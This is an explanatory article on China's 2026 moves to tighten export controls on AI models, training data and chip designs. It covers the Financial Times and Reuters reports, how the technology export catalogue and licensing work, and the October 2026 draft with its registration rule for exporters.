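# China's plans for wider export controls on AI and chips: the Financial Times report of July 2026 and what followed

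## What the Financial Times reported on 21 July 2026

On 21 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese government was considering tighter export controls on AI and chips. Regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which oversees China's export rules, had been asking the country's leading AI and chip companies how to stop the West from acquiring advanced Chinese technology and the most promising start-ups. Zijing Wu and Ryan McMorrow wrote the article, according to a press digest from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The article (the July report) described a consultation in which officials had put ideas to companies but had not yet decided on any of them.

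An export control is a rule that bars certain things from leaving a country or requires government permission for them to leave. It can apply to knowledge as well as goods, so emailing a blueprint to a foreign customer may count as an export. In AI the best-known examples are American. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how in December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory, a component critical to AI computing, aiming to degrade China's AI industry. China already had controls on rare-earth processing and some battery technology. The July report was about extending them to Chinese AI. Foreigners now had more reason to want that technology, because five days before the report the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones.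 Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) noted that the launch coincided with a speech by President Xi Jinping at China's flagship AI conference.

### The four proposals

Reuters summarised the article the same day, and its summary, which appears in The Express Tribune's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026), is the form in which most people outside the newspaper's subscribers met it. MOFCOM had sounded out companies on four possible controls:

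- limits on foreign users downloading the weights of Chinese AI models;
- limits on sending abroad the key data that companies use to train those models;
- restrictions to prevent overseas chipmakers, among them Qualcomm and TSMC, from producing advanced chips from designs by Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance;
- controls on foreign acquisitions of strategic technology in areas such as agentic AI.

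The ministry had spoken with AI companies about models and data, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, a start-up that now trades as Z.ai. The new measures would probably be added to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which sets out which civilian technologies need permission to leave China. The government revises the catalogue from time to time and could include the measures in the next version.

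The idea of limiting downloads depends on the difference between having a model and using one. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model's output is good. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer has no practical way of getting it back. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have some open-weight models and others that they keep closed.

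Customers of a closed model use it through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and return the answer. The weights never leave those servers, so the provider can refuse a customer or cut one off later. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* said that a limit on weights would not necessarily stop foreigners from using Chinese models through cloud services, but would make it hard for developers to run, modify or build directly on them. In the week of the July report, for example, customers could already pay to use Kimi K3 but could not yet download it, because Moonshot had set the release of the weights for 27 July, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) explained.

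The chip proposal relies on a division of labour between companies that design chips and foundries, which manufacture chips designed by others. Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance design AI chips. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. In China, CSIS counted basically one firm potentially capable of making advanced AI chips, the foundry SMIC. Qualcomm's inclusion in the proposal is odd because it designs chips and hires foundries to make them. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific wrote of limits on "making or commercialising" chips based on Chinese designs, which would fit a firm that took a Chinese design and sold the product. Reuters wrote only of producing them. Either the ministry meant to cover more than contract manufacture, or someone between the meeting and the newspaper used "chipmaker" loosely.

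Agentic AI, the one field that the acquisition proposal singles out, refers to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. The proposal came after Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes such agents, for $2 billion and the Chinese authorities ordered the two companies to undo the deal.

Some of the reported wording is less clear than the list above suggests. According to Reuters' summary, MOFCOM had talked to the AI companies about "limiting the transfer of key data for the training of their models overseas". "Overseas" could modify "transfer", which would mean the concern is data leaving China, or "training", which would mean the concern is Chinese companies training their models in foreign data centres. Most retellings follow the first reading, which is probably right because the limits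 would be imposed through an export list.

According to the same sentence, the talks also covered "allowing" foreign users to download weights. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) takes this to mean that officials asked the companies whether to allow downloads. Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* takes it to mean that officials raised the possibility of restricting downloads. The difference matters because a ministry that asks companies whether downloads should continue may be open to hearing that they should.

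### How good the evidence was

The July report relies on two unnamed people whom the Financial Times described as involved in the discussions. Participants are better placed to say what officials asked than people who only heard about a meeting. The newspaper did not say whether the two represented the companies or the government. If they worked for the companies, they had an interest in the outcome, since the same sources said technology companies had warned regulators that some of the measures would slow their AI work. An account from a firm hoping to prevent a rule can be accurate and still give most space to the proposals the firm dislikes. This is no reason to think the report wrong, but its list of topics deserves more trust than any impression it gives of how close the ministry was to acting on them.

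Reuters could not immediately verify the report. It asked MOFCOM and six of the companies involved for comment, including Alibaba, Huawei and TSMC, but had no reply from any of them when it published its summary. The lack of a response within a day is little evidence for or against the report, because Chinese ministries often leave such requests unanswered and a company in consultation with its regulator has good reason not to discuss it.

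The accounts agree that regulators were weighing industry feedback before making a final choice, but they differ slightly in emphasis. Reuters wrote that the proposals were under consideration, while the fullest retelling, *Китай рассматривает возможность усиления экспортного контроля за ИИ-моделями и чипами* (2026) by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, cites the sources as saying that most of the proposals were still under discussion. UNN's wording suggests that one or two may have gone further, though neither account indicates which.

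### What Reuters left out, and what others added

Reuters' summary, a few hundred words long, omits a qualification that changes the meaning of the story. China would still let overseas customers use its models and services. OODA Loop's one-paragraph brief, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, and UNN both include that sentence. Tom's Hardware and TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) report the same thing in their own words. Anyone who read only Reuters could easily have concluded that Beijing was considering cutting foreigners off from Chinese AI. According to the fuller accounts, it was considering keeping them as customers but no longer giving them the model files.

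Several other details are missing from Reuters' summary and appear in UNN's retelling:

- The acquisition controls were mainly meant to close a loophole that, in Beijing's view, had made the Manus purchase possible. Tom's Hardware reports this too. In undoing that deal, regulators had relied on a security review of the investment instead of export controls, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *The Manus Decision* (2026).
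- The companies had warned that some of the stricter measures would slow their AI development and damage China's chances in the technology race. TechRepublic gives a version of the warning in which the harm comes from fewer people abroad adopting Chinese technology.
- The revision of the catalogue would be the most significant in years, and it reflected Beijing's confidence that China now led the world in some areas of AI.

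These outlets all worked from one Financial Times article, so four of them repeating a sentence is good evidence that the newspaper printed it, but no further evidence that it is true.

Other retellings departed from the article and somewhat influenced how people understood the plan. Tom's Hardware said in its headline that China might ban local companies from using TSMC. Reuters and UNN describe a narrower restriction on overseas companies producing *advanced* chips from Chinese designs. The two measures might have much the same effect on Huawei's or Alibaba's best AI chips. But a general ban on using TSMC would also cover the many ordinary chips that Chinese firms pay foreign manufacturers to make, and nothing in the other accounts suggests that the ministry proposed one.

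The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* differs more from the other accounts. It says the Financial Times reported that officials were considering clearer criteria for granting licences and tighter checks on end users (the people or firms that finally receive an exported item). Both measures are plausible because they are standard in export-control systems, but no other account of the article mentions them. The Next Web also describes bringing finished AI accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) under licensing, whereas the other accounts concern designs. It seems best to leave these details out of any description of what MOFCOM proposed until another source supports them.

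### The Reuters report of 7 July

Two weeks before the Financial Times report, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met top technology companies over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. Reuters cited three people familiar with the discussions, and the Straits Times carried the story in full as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. MOFCOM led the meetings, which also included officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency that had ordered Meta to unwind the Manus purchase in April.

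Reuters was careful about how many of its sources stood behind each point, and the numbers are worth keeping:

| What the sources told Reuters | Sources |
|---|---|
| The authorities held meetings about restricting overseas access to top models | Three |
| The limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones | Two |
| The scope was not settled, and the limits might apply only to future models | Two |
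| Officials discussed using national security law to punish people who leak or steal companies' AI technology | One |
| Officials raised new restrictions on who can fund Chinese AI start-ups | One |

The two most striking items, treating leaks as a national security matter and restricting who may invest, each come from a single unnamed person. Reuters described the funding restriction in general terms. Foreign investors are the obvious target, given the Manus affair and the rules on overseas deals that China had issued in early June, but the source did not say so in the published text.

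Two of the sources also said that one motive was Chinese authorities' deep worry about Mythos, a cybersecurity model built by the American company Anthropic. The authorities feared that Mythos might find and exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against China. In June, the United States had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, the company's most advanced model for the general public. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added new safeguards.

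Reuters could not find out how a Chinese restriction would work. As a possible indication, it cited a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarized in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. The participants suggested three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and either no public release or use only inside China for the most sensitive frontier models. The Next Web later presented these tiers as part of the ministry's own talks. Reuters did not report that, and the legal scholars' proposal does not bind regulators.

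When the Financial Times article appeared, Entrepreneur Asia Pacific concluded that the scope of the deliberations had broadened. This is right about the list of technologies, since the Reuters exclusive does not mention training data or chip designs. Nor does it mention the catalogue, which gave the vague idea of "limits" an existing legal form. The concern with start-ups had also shifted from who may fund them to who may buy them.

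The Financial Times report describes narrower limits on access to the models themselves. Reuters' sources included closed models among those that officials might restrict. A closed model has no public weights, so limiting overseas access to it can only mean refusing foreigners the online service or launching the model in China alone. The Financial Times' sources said that service would continue. The ministry may have softened its position during those two weeks, after hearing from companies that earn money abroad. Alternatively, different people may have left the same meetings with different impressions, or officials may have raised the harsher option once and Reuters' sources remembered it. The published accounts do not show which explanation is right. None of the retellings of the Financial Times report mentions the idea of prosecuting leaks under national security law. Officials may have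 dropped it, or the newspaper's two sources may just have had nothing to say about it.

The two stories make it hard to doubt that the meetings happened, because both describe the same ministry consulting the same three AI companies about the same broad question. However, one person could have spoken to both newsrooms, and neither cited a document. The first public text came on 16 October 2026, when MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, as The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. The Financial Times' sources had correctly identified the catalogue as the means of widening the controls.

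## How China licenses technology exports

Chinese companies may export most technology without a licence. They have to register the contract, but it is valid even if they don't. The exceptions are listed in the catalogue, which MOFCOM compiles with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those listed as restricted.

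The catalogue's legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and, for the details, the State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import and Export* (2020), the current version of rules that took effect in 2002. China revised the law in December 2025. The revision added protecting national sovereignty, security and development interests to the purposes listed in the opening article, according to the side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts in Wei's *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025). It also brought stricter penalties for technology-related violations, according to Caixin Global's *China revises foreign trade law to include national security* (2025). The revised law took effect on 1 March 2026, so it was already in force when MOFCOM met the AI companies that summer.

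### What the catalogue covers

The December 2023 edition of the catalogue gives four grounds for prohibiting an export:

- national security, the public interest or public morals;
- the health or safety of people, animals, plants or the environment;
- a requirement in another Chinese law or regulation;
- a treaty that China has joined.

The same four grounds apply to restricting an export, so the ministries decide case by case which class a technology belongs in. Keeping an industrial lead is not one of the four, but the "public interest" is broad enough to cover it, and much of the list is hard to explain otherwise. The prohibited technologies include rare-earth separation, satellite encryption, the making of Xuan paper (a traditional paper for calligraphy) and the key acupuncture points for brain surgery under acupuncture anaesthesia.

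Each entry has a code, a general name and a set of "control points", which define what the entry covers. In the code 086501X, for example, 08 is the year of the entry (2008), 65 is the software industry, 01 is a serial number and X means restricted. The code for a prohibited entry ends in J. The ministries can add control points to an old entry without changing its code, so a code that begins with 08 may cover technology that hardly existed in 2008.

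The Regulations define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This includes selling or licensing a patent, passing on a trade secret and providing a technical service. The definition also covers transfers "by other means", so a company cannot avoid it by using an unusual form of contract.

### One technology from application to licence

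Speech-recognition software made specially for the Chinese language is a restricted technology. If a company in Hangzhou wants to license such software to a customer in Singapore, it applies to the commerce department of its province, Zhejiang. The Regulations give the decision to the national ministry, but the 2009 Measures on prohibited and restricted technology exports delegate it to the provincial commerce and science departments. If the software involves a state secret, the company must pass a separate secrecy review before it applies.

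The province has 30 working days to decide. Commerce officials consider whether the export fits China's trade policy, industrial policy and international commitments. The science department convenes experts, who consider national security, whether the deal fits science and industrial technology policy, and whether it would help China sell equipment and high-tech products. Because security is only one of these criteria, a province can refuse an export that poses no security risk if it does not suit industrial policy.

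If the province approves, it issues a letter of intent valid for three years. Until the company has this letter, it may not negotiate substantively with the customer or make any binding promise, so the government can stop a sale before the parties have agreed on anything. Importing restricted technology is easier, because a Chinese importer may sign the contract first and submit it with the application.

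Once it has the letter, the company negotiates and signs the contract. It then submits the contract, a list of the documents and drawings it will hand over, and proof of both parties' legal status. The commerce department has 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and decide on the licence. The contract takes effect on the day the department issues the licence. If the parties later change its main terms, they must apply again. Together, the two reviews can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, plus time for negotiation and any secrecy review.

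A company that exports prohibited technology, or restricted technology without a licence, can be prosecuted for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. For less serious cases, the Regulations provide for a warning, confiscation of the proceeds and a fine of one to five times their value, and MOFCOM may also revoke the company's right to trade abroad. A company that exceeds the terms of its licence can be fined up to three times the proceeds. An applicant who disagrees with a decision can ask for an administrative review or go to court.

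This procedure suits a sale to a known buyer but fits poorly with a model that anyone may download, because the developer has no buyer to negotiate with and no individual contract to submit.

### The separate system for dual-use items

China's best-known export controls, on rare earths and other critical minerals, belong to a different system under the Export Control Law of 2020. That law covers dual-use items, which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. In *Rethinking Technology Export Controls*, a newsletter from the consultancy Trivium China, Polk (2026) describes the dual-use controls as a means of retaliation in the dispute with Washington and the catalogue as routine industrial policy of a kind most advanced economies have.

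The July report pointed to the catalogue, not the dual-use system. The difference matters because the ministries can add a technology to the catalogue without showing that it has any military use, and because the two systems differ in how far they reach.

The catalogue applies when technology crosses China's border. The dual-use regulations of 2024 also apply when a Chinese citizen or organisation supplies a controlled item to a foreigner, wherever that happens. If an engineer in Beijing gave a controlled file to an American colleague in the same office, this would count as an export under the dual-use regulations. On a literal reading of the catalogue's definition, it would not count as one until the file left the country.

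The dual-use rules can also cover what foreigners do abroad. *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例」が公布、12/1施行（速報）* (2024), from the Japanese trade-control research centre CISTEC, compares them to the American rules on re-exports. MOFCOM first formally applied this power in October 2025, as the newsletter Geopolitechs explains. Announcement 61 required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if the producer had used Chinese rare-earth technology. Announcement 62, issued the same day, forbade Chinese citizens to give material help to rare-earth production abroad without a licence, and made it an offence to publish controlled technology that was not yet public. MOFCOM suspended both announcements a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States, so they are better evidence of what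 the law allows than of what exporters face today.

Under the Regulations behind the catalogue, MOFCOM can punish a company for sending a chip design to Taiwan without a licence, but it has no direct power over a foreign manufacturer that already has the design. A catalogue entry also doesn't single out a country or a customer, although officials can consider the buyer when they review an application. Dual-use controls can single out either. The law firm Han Kun's *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026) describes how MOFCOM banned all dual-use exports to Japanese military users in January 2026.

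A technology can come under both systems. The 2023 catalogue already prohibited the export of rare-earth separation technology when Announcement 62 also brought it under the Export Control Law. The same could happen to AI. Announcement 61 provided for case-by-case review of exports for use in AI with potential military applications, which suggests that MOFCOM already regarded some AI as a military matter.

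### TikTok and the AI entries before 2026

On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later the Chinese ministries amended the catalogue, adding restrictions on AI and network-security technologies, according to China Justice Observer, a legal information site. The additions included "personalised information push" technology based on data analysis, which describes the system that chooses videos for TikTok's users. After the entry took effect, ByteDance needed a Chinese licence to transfer its recommendation algorithm to an American buyer, although the entry names no company.

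No sale went through that year, partly because of the listing and partly because of lawsuits and a change of president in the United States. The listing mattered long after that first dispute. TikTok was still a key issue when American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid in September 2025, according to a Chinese commentator quoted by Geopolitechs. Beijing could still approve a deal if it liked the terms, because the ministries had restricted the algorithm but not prohibited it. The episode makes Polk's division between geopolitical and routine controls hard to accept, since the ministries used the supposedly routine list during a dispute with Washington.

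By the end of 2023 the catalogue restricted the following AI technologies under the code 086501X:

- personalised recommendation;
- speech recognition and speech synthesis made specially for Chinese and China's minority languages;
- AI interfaces and automatic exam marking made specially for those languages;
- machine translation from Chinese, if the system scores above 4.5 out of 5;
- processing of minority languages;
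- recognition of printed and handwritten Chinese characters.

The character-recognition items include samples of handwriting and print and collections of Chinese text, so restricting training data was not an entirely new idea in 2026, although this older control is very narrow. Other parts of the catalogue restrict drones' navigation and obstacle-avoidance algorithms, some lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers) and the technology for building supercomputers.

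None of these entries mentions large language models or their weights. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot is an AI interface, but the entry on AI interfaces covers only technology made specially for Chinese and minority languages, and the leading Chinese models work in many languages. If Beijing wanted to control these models without ambiguity, it needed new entries.

Parts of the list are also very old. It still restricts Videotex, a way of showing text on television screens that predates the web, and a "parallel graph-reduction intelligent workstation", a type of computer that belongs to an earlier era of AI research. The threshold for a supercomputer is 97 trillion operations, which a single modern AI chip exceeds in a second at the low precision that AI uses. Chinese state researchers made a similar complaint in a paper of March 2026, which Polk describes. They called the management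 of the catalogue "weak" and proposed that the government restrict a technology only if it passed three tests:

- it is strategically important and China leads the world in it;
- it is mature enough to control, and buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere;
- the restriction would not cost China more than its rivals.

In a trial, the researchers identified 63 technologies in which China led or was competing for the lead. They lacked the time and data to check whether buyers had alternatives or what restrictions would cost, so the 63 are not a list of planned controls. The paper is not government policy, but it shows that four months before the July report, people close to the government thought the catalogue needed an overhaul.

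### How long a draft takes to become law

The ministries published drafts of the last two revisions before adopting them. They released the first draft on 30 December 2022, took comments until 28 January 2023, and published the final text on 21 December 2023, just under a year after the draft. The second revision, which restricted the technology for making battery cathode materials, took a little over six months. CISTEC gives its comment period as 2 January to 1 February 2025, and the ministries adopted it on 15 July, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025) from JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency.

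If the October 2026 draft takes between six months and a year, like these two, it will become law between late April and early October 2027, though two cases are not much to base a forecast on. The 2022 draft, the slower of the two, deleted, amended or added 75 entries, while the 2025 revision changed only a handful. With 40 additions, the October draft is closer in scale to the 2022 draft. But it could move faster, because AI is a higher priority for Beijing than most of what was in the 2022 draft, and the August 2020 change showed that the ministries can act within weeks of a foreign threat.

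The ministries also changed the 2022 draft considerably before they adopted it. The draft had 139 entries, 24 prohibited and 115 restricted, and the final catalogue had 134, with all of the reduction in the restricted class. Several of the changes affected whole industries:

- The draft restricted the technology for making large silicon wafers for solar panels. The final text left it out.
- The draft restricted all lidar for vehicles. The final text restricts lidar of any kind, but only if it exceeds one of several performance thresholds, such as a range of more than two kilometres.
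- The draft prohibited the export of human gene-editing technology in general, including the widely used CRISPR method. The final text prohibits only ethically disputed editing of human reproductive cells that could cause serious harm.
- The draft restricted speech recognition for Chinese. The final text added the word "specially", so a general system that also handles Chinese probably falls outside it.

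Most of these changes narrowed the controls, so the AI companies had reason to expect that comments on a draft could change it. But the ministries may later restore an entry they drop. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 12 of the 40 additions in the October draft concern solar power.

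## The October 2026 draft and the registration rule

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed 40 additions to the catalogue and ordered exporters of those technologies to start registering with MOFCOM the same day. The announcement (商务部, 2026) leaves the list of technologies to an annex. Twenty-three of the additions are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

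The AI additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other additions range from making perovskite solar modules to genetically modifying pathogens, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

A MOFCOM spokesperson explained the draft in a question-and-answer statement, which 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) prints in full. The spokesperson called the revision routine and said most entries have specific technical thresholds. The controls do not cover products made with a listed technology, except some solar equipment.

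The ministries had been working on the text since the first half of the year and had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post of 22 October by 玉渊谭天, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part, told the account that officials had kept adjusting the control points of some AI entries since a first draft a few months earlier, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The post was written to reassure, so its claim about the companies' concerns needs some caution. But it supports the July report's main point that there was a consultation, which by the summer probably concerned a written draft.

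From 16 October to 15 November, the public could comment by email, fax or letter on the choice of technologies, the thresholds, the controls and the exemptions. The ministries asked for each commenter's name, employer and contact details, and anyone writing for an organisation had to add its official seal, so a company could not object without identifying itself to its own regulator.

### What is proposed and what already binds

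The additions are still a proposal. Until the ministries adopt a final text, the old catalogue applies, and a company needs a licence for one of the 40 technologies only if an older entry already covers it. Some of the coverage was unclear about this. Chan (2026) correctly described a draft, but the title, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, suggests that the restrictions had begun, when only registration had.

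| AI technology | Until the catalogue changes | If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| On the draft's prohibited list | Register before exporting | No export |
| On the draft's restricted list | Register before exporting | Ordinary licence |
| On the restricted list, but exported in a favoured situation such as a new open-source release | Register before exporting | Automatic licence |
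| Already public | Probably nothing | Nothing |

On a literal reading of the top row, a company may for now register and then export a technology that the ministries intend to prohibit. Other laws, such as those on state secrets, might still stop it. The company would also have told MOFCOM in advance what it was sending and to whom, so the loophole is probably smaller than it looks.

### How a company registers

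Suppose a developer in Shanghai has built a large model but never published it, and a telecoms company in Brazil wants a licence to run the model on its own machines. The Shanghai developer must register because it is the exporter, while the Brazilian customer doesn't have to file anything.

The developer begins by comparing its model with the annex. MOFCOM leaves this judgement to exporters, though the spokesperson invited companies that run into difficulty to consult the two ministries. If the model matches an entry, the developer then checks whether the deal is of a kind that requires registration. The announcement lists these situations:

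- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent;
- licensing technology held in China for use abroad;
- a change that makes a foreign party the technology's owner or actual controller;
- any other situation that MOFCOM specifies by notice.

The Brazilian deal is a licence for use abroad, so the developer logs on to MOFCOM's online system for technology trade. It enters basic information about itself and the customer, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. It generally needs a separate form for each technology, but it may put several on one form if it is sending them to the same customer at once.

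It must do all this before the export takes place. The rule also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. If the developer had signed the contract in September and delivered half the files, it would still have to register.

The duty has no fixed end date. It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, after which restricted technologies will need a licence instead.

Registration is a much lighter requirement than licensing, and *Beijing's Turn* (2026), Token Runner's short annotated film about the draft, distinguishes the two. The announcement sets no criteria for refusing a registration, no period for reviewing one, and no penalty of its own for failing to register. The rule resembles the contract registration that China already requires for freely exportable technology, except that exporters must register before the technology leaves the country.

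MOFCOM said its purposes were to gauge demand for these exports, manage them more scientifically and guard against risk. The first is plausible, because the state researchers who tested criteria for the catalogue in March 2026 lacked data on what restrictions would cost. A few months of forms would show who buys Chinese AI technology, where and for how much. The forms also give officials early notice of a sale they might want to stop by other means.

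The listed situations are narrower than the Regulations' definition of an export, which includes technical services. If a Chinese engineer taught a foreign client's staff an unpublished technique from the annex, that would be a technical service but not clearly a transfer of ownership, a licence or a change of control. MOFCOM can close such gaps by notice.

### Public technology and automatic licences

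The draft softens the AI controls in two general ways. One is to exempt AI technology that is already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper, so exporting it requires no licence.

In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, 荣 (2026) applies the exclusion to specific models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is exempt from the controls however highly it ranks, because DeepSeek has published its full weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The exclusion does not cover ERNIE 5.0, because it is closed.

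This seems right for the weights, but a developer can publish a model's weights and keep its training code and methods secret. The draft extends to training methods, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). If DeepSeek licensed an unpublished training method to a foreign company, the fact that anyone can download the resulting model would probably not help DeepSeek.

Automatic licences are for technology that is still under control. A company would have to declare the export, but MOFCOM says that it could then go ahead almost at once. The ministry named these situations:

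- releasing AI technology as open source;
- exports for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad;
- having chips manufactured abroad;
- joint research that uses resources abroad;
- taking part in setting international standards.

It also promised "more convenience and support" for technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for capacity-building, sharing technology and drawing up common rules, but did not explain what this would involve.

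An automatic licence could save much of the nine weeks that official review of an ordinary licence can take. But the ministries have not published a procedure for it, and the Dacheng lawyers told 玉渊谭天 that their main concern now was whether clearer operating guidance would follow. An automatic licence also cannot be used to export a prohibited technology.

The exclusion and the automatic licence apply to the same open-weight model at different times. Before release, the weights are not public, so the developer of a model on the restricted list needs an automatic licence to publish them. Once they are public, the exclusion applies and anyone may pass them on. MOFCOM can therefore control the weights only at release. If it nearly always grants the licence at once, the requirement amounts to a notification. If officials start holding back some releases, they can do so through the same procedure,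 without amending the catalogue. MOFCOM has promised to be lenient, but only in a draft and a spokesperson's statement.

It is unclear which rule applies to a new academic paper that details a restricted technique. The exclusion covers work that researchers have already published, and the list of automatic licences mentions open-source releases but not new papers. The list is open-ended, so the ministries may intend to include papers. The announcement also doesn't give a date by which technology must have become public to qualify for the exclusion. The natural reading is that it must be public at the time of export, but the final text could set an earlier cut-off, which would leave later releases under control.

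### Malicious code and software vulnerabilities

Two of the AI entries concern technology for cyberattacks. The ministries would prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Mutating code means rewriting it so that it still works but security software no longer recognises it. The ministries would also restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in.

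The spokesperson singled out malicious code in explaining why AI needed new controls, saying such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, or to get around the country's security defences. In the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities", it might threaten both China and other countries. The spokesperson did not explain why vulnerability discovery would be restricted rather than banned. One obvious reason is that defenders look for the same flaws to repair them, and a ban would prevent Chinese security companies from selling the technology behind a useful service abroad.

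None of the accounts of the July report mentions these entries, but they fit the fear of Anthropic's Mythos model that Reuters' sources had described two weeks before that report. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), an October Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, again linked Beijing's worries to Mythos and added that Chinese companies were trying to develop their own versions. An export control would keep a Chinese equivalent from reaching foreign governments or criminals who might use it against Chinese systems, though it would not protect China from an American model.

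General models that can write malicious code or find vulnerabilities, among many other things, are a harder case. They include the most capable coding models, and the spokesperson did not explain in the statement how exporters should treat them. If the entries cover only specialised tools, they will leave out some of the most powerful systems, but if they cover any model with either ability, the prohibition could apply to models whose developers had expected an automatic licence.

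### The first registrations

The first known use of the new system came within a week. On 22 October 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese AI company, had completed registration.

The evidence is better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered some recently released and forthcoming models for open-source release and licensing overseas, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型* (2026). A listed company has good reason to be accurate in such a filing. For DeepSeek, the only source is the state-affiliated account. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

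English-language reports made the event sound more like a grant of permission than it was. In Stan's translation, the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the result an approval. A closer translation of the Chinese is "completed the registration formalities, and completed open-sourcing and licensing for use overseas". The Chinese doesn't mention rights, and there were none to grant under the announcement. As ChinaTechNews explains, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

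If the weights of MiniMax's recently released models were already public, the company may not have needed to register them, because of the exclusion for public technology. It may have had licensing deals under way that covered more than the published files, or it may have been cautious. MOFCOM may also want to be told about open releases even when the exclusion applies. MiniMax evidently found some way to complete the form, although the form has fields for a recipient, a destination and a value, and a public download has no particular recipient.

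Still, two companies completed the new procedure in at most six days, and for at least one of them it covered models that had not yet been released. The founder of a start-up that sells AI to businesses abroad told 财联社 that smaller companies had previously had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and had often held back. The founder expected other developers to follow the two companies' example. But both companies are prominent and state media had reason to showcase them, so their experience may not be typical of a small firm that files without publicity.

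### The catalogue since the comment period closed

As of 6 December 2026, three weeks after the comment period ended, there was no sign that the ministries had published a final catalogue or an amended draft. Token Runner had found neither on MOFCOM's website on 28 October, while comments were still open. A revision could have gone unnoticed, but companies and the press were watching the draft closely.

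Three weeks without an announcement is normal, since both previous revisions took more than five months to finish after comments closed. Until the ministries finish this revision, exporters of the 23 AI technologies have to register, and the registration thresholds may still change.

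## Model weights: downloads and remote access

Limits on downloading model weights would affect more people outside China than any of the other three proposals in the July report. Developers in many countries build products on Chinese open-weight models, often without paying the company that made them. The October draft would let developers keep the models they already have but require a licence for new releases of the largest and strongest ones.

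### What a download gives a foreign user

Suppose a hospital group in Germany wants to use a Chinese model to summarise patient records. If it downloads the weights, it can run the model on its own servers, and no record leaves its network. It can train the model further on its own notes to handle German medical abbreviations better. It also has a fixed version that keeps working if the developer raises prices, withdraws the model or goes bankrupt.

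With API access alone, the hospital has to send each record to the provider's servers. It can build applications on the model, and the provider may offer some customisation, but the provider decides which changes to allow and can end the service. Anthropic's customers lost access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, when the company switched off the models to comply with an American order, and nobody outside the company had a copy to use instead. The order came only days after the models' release, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

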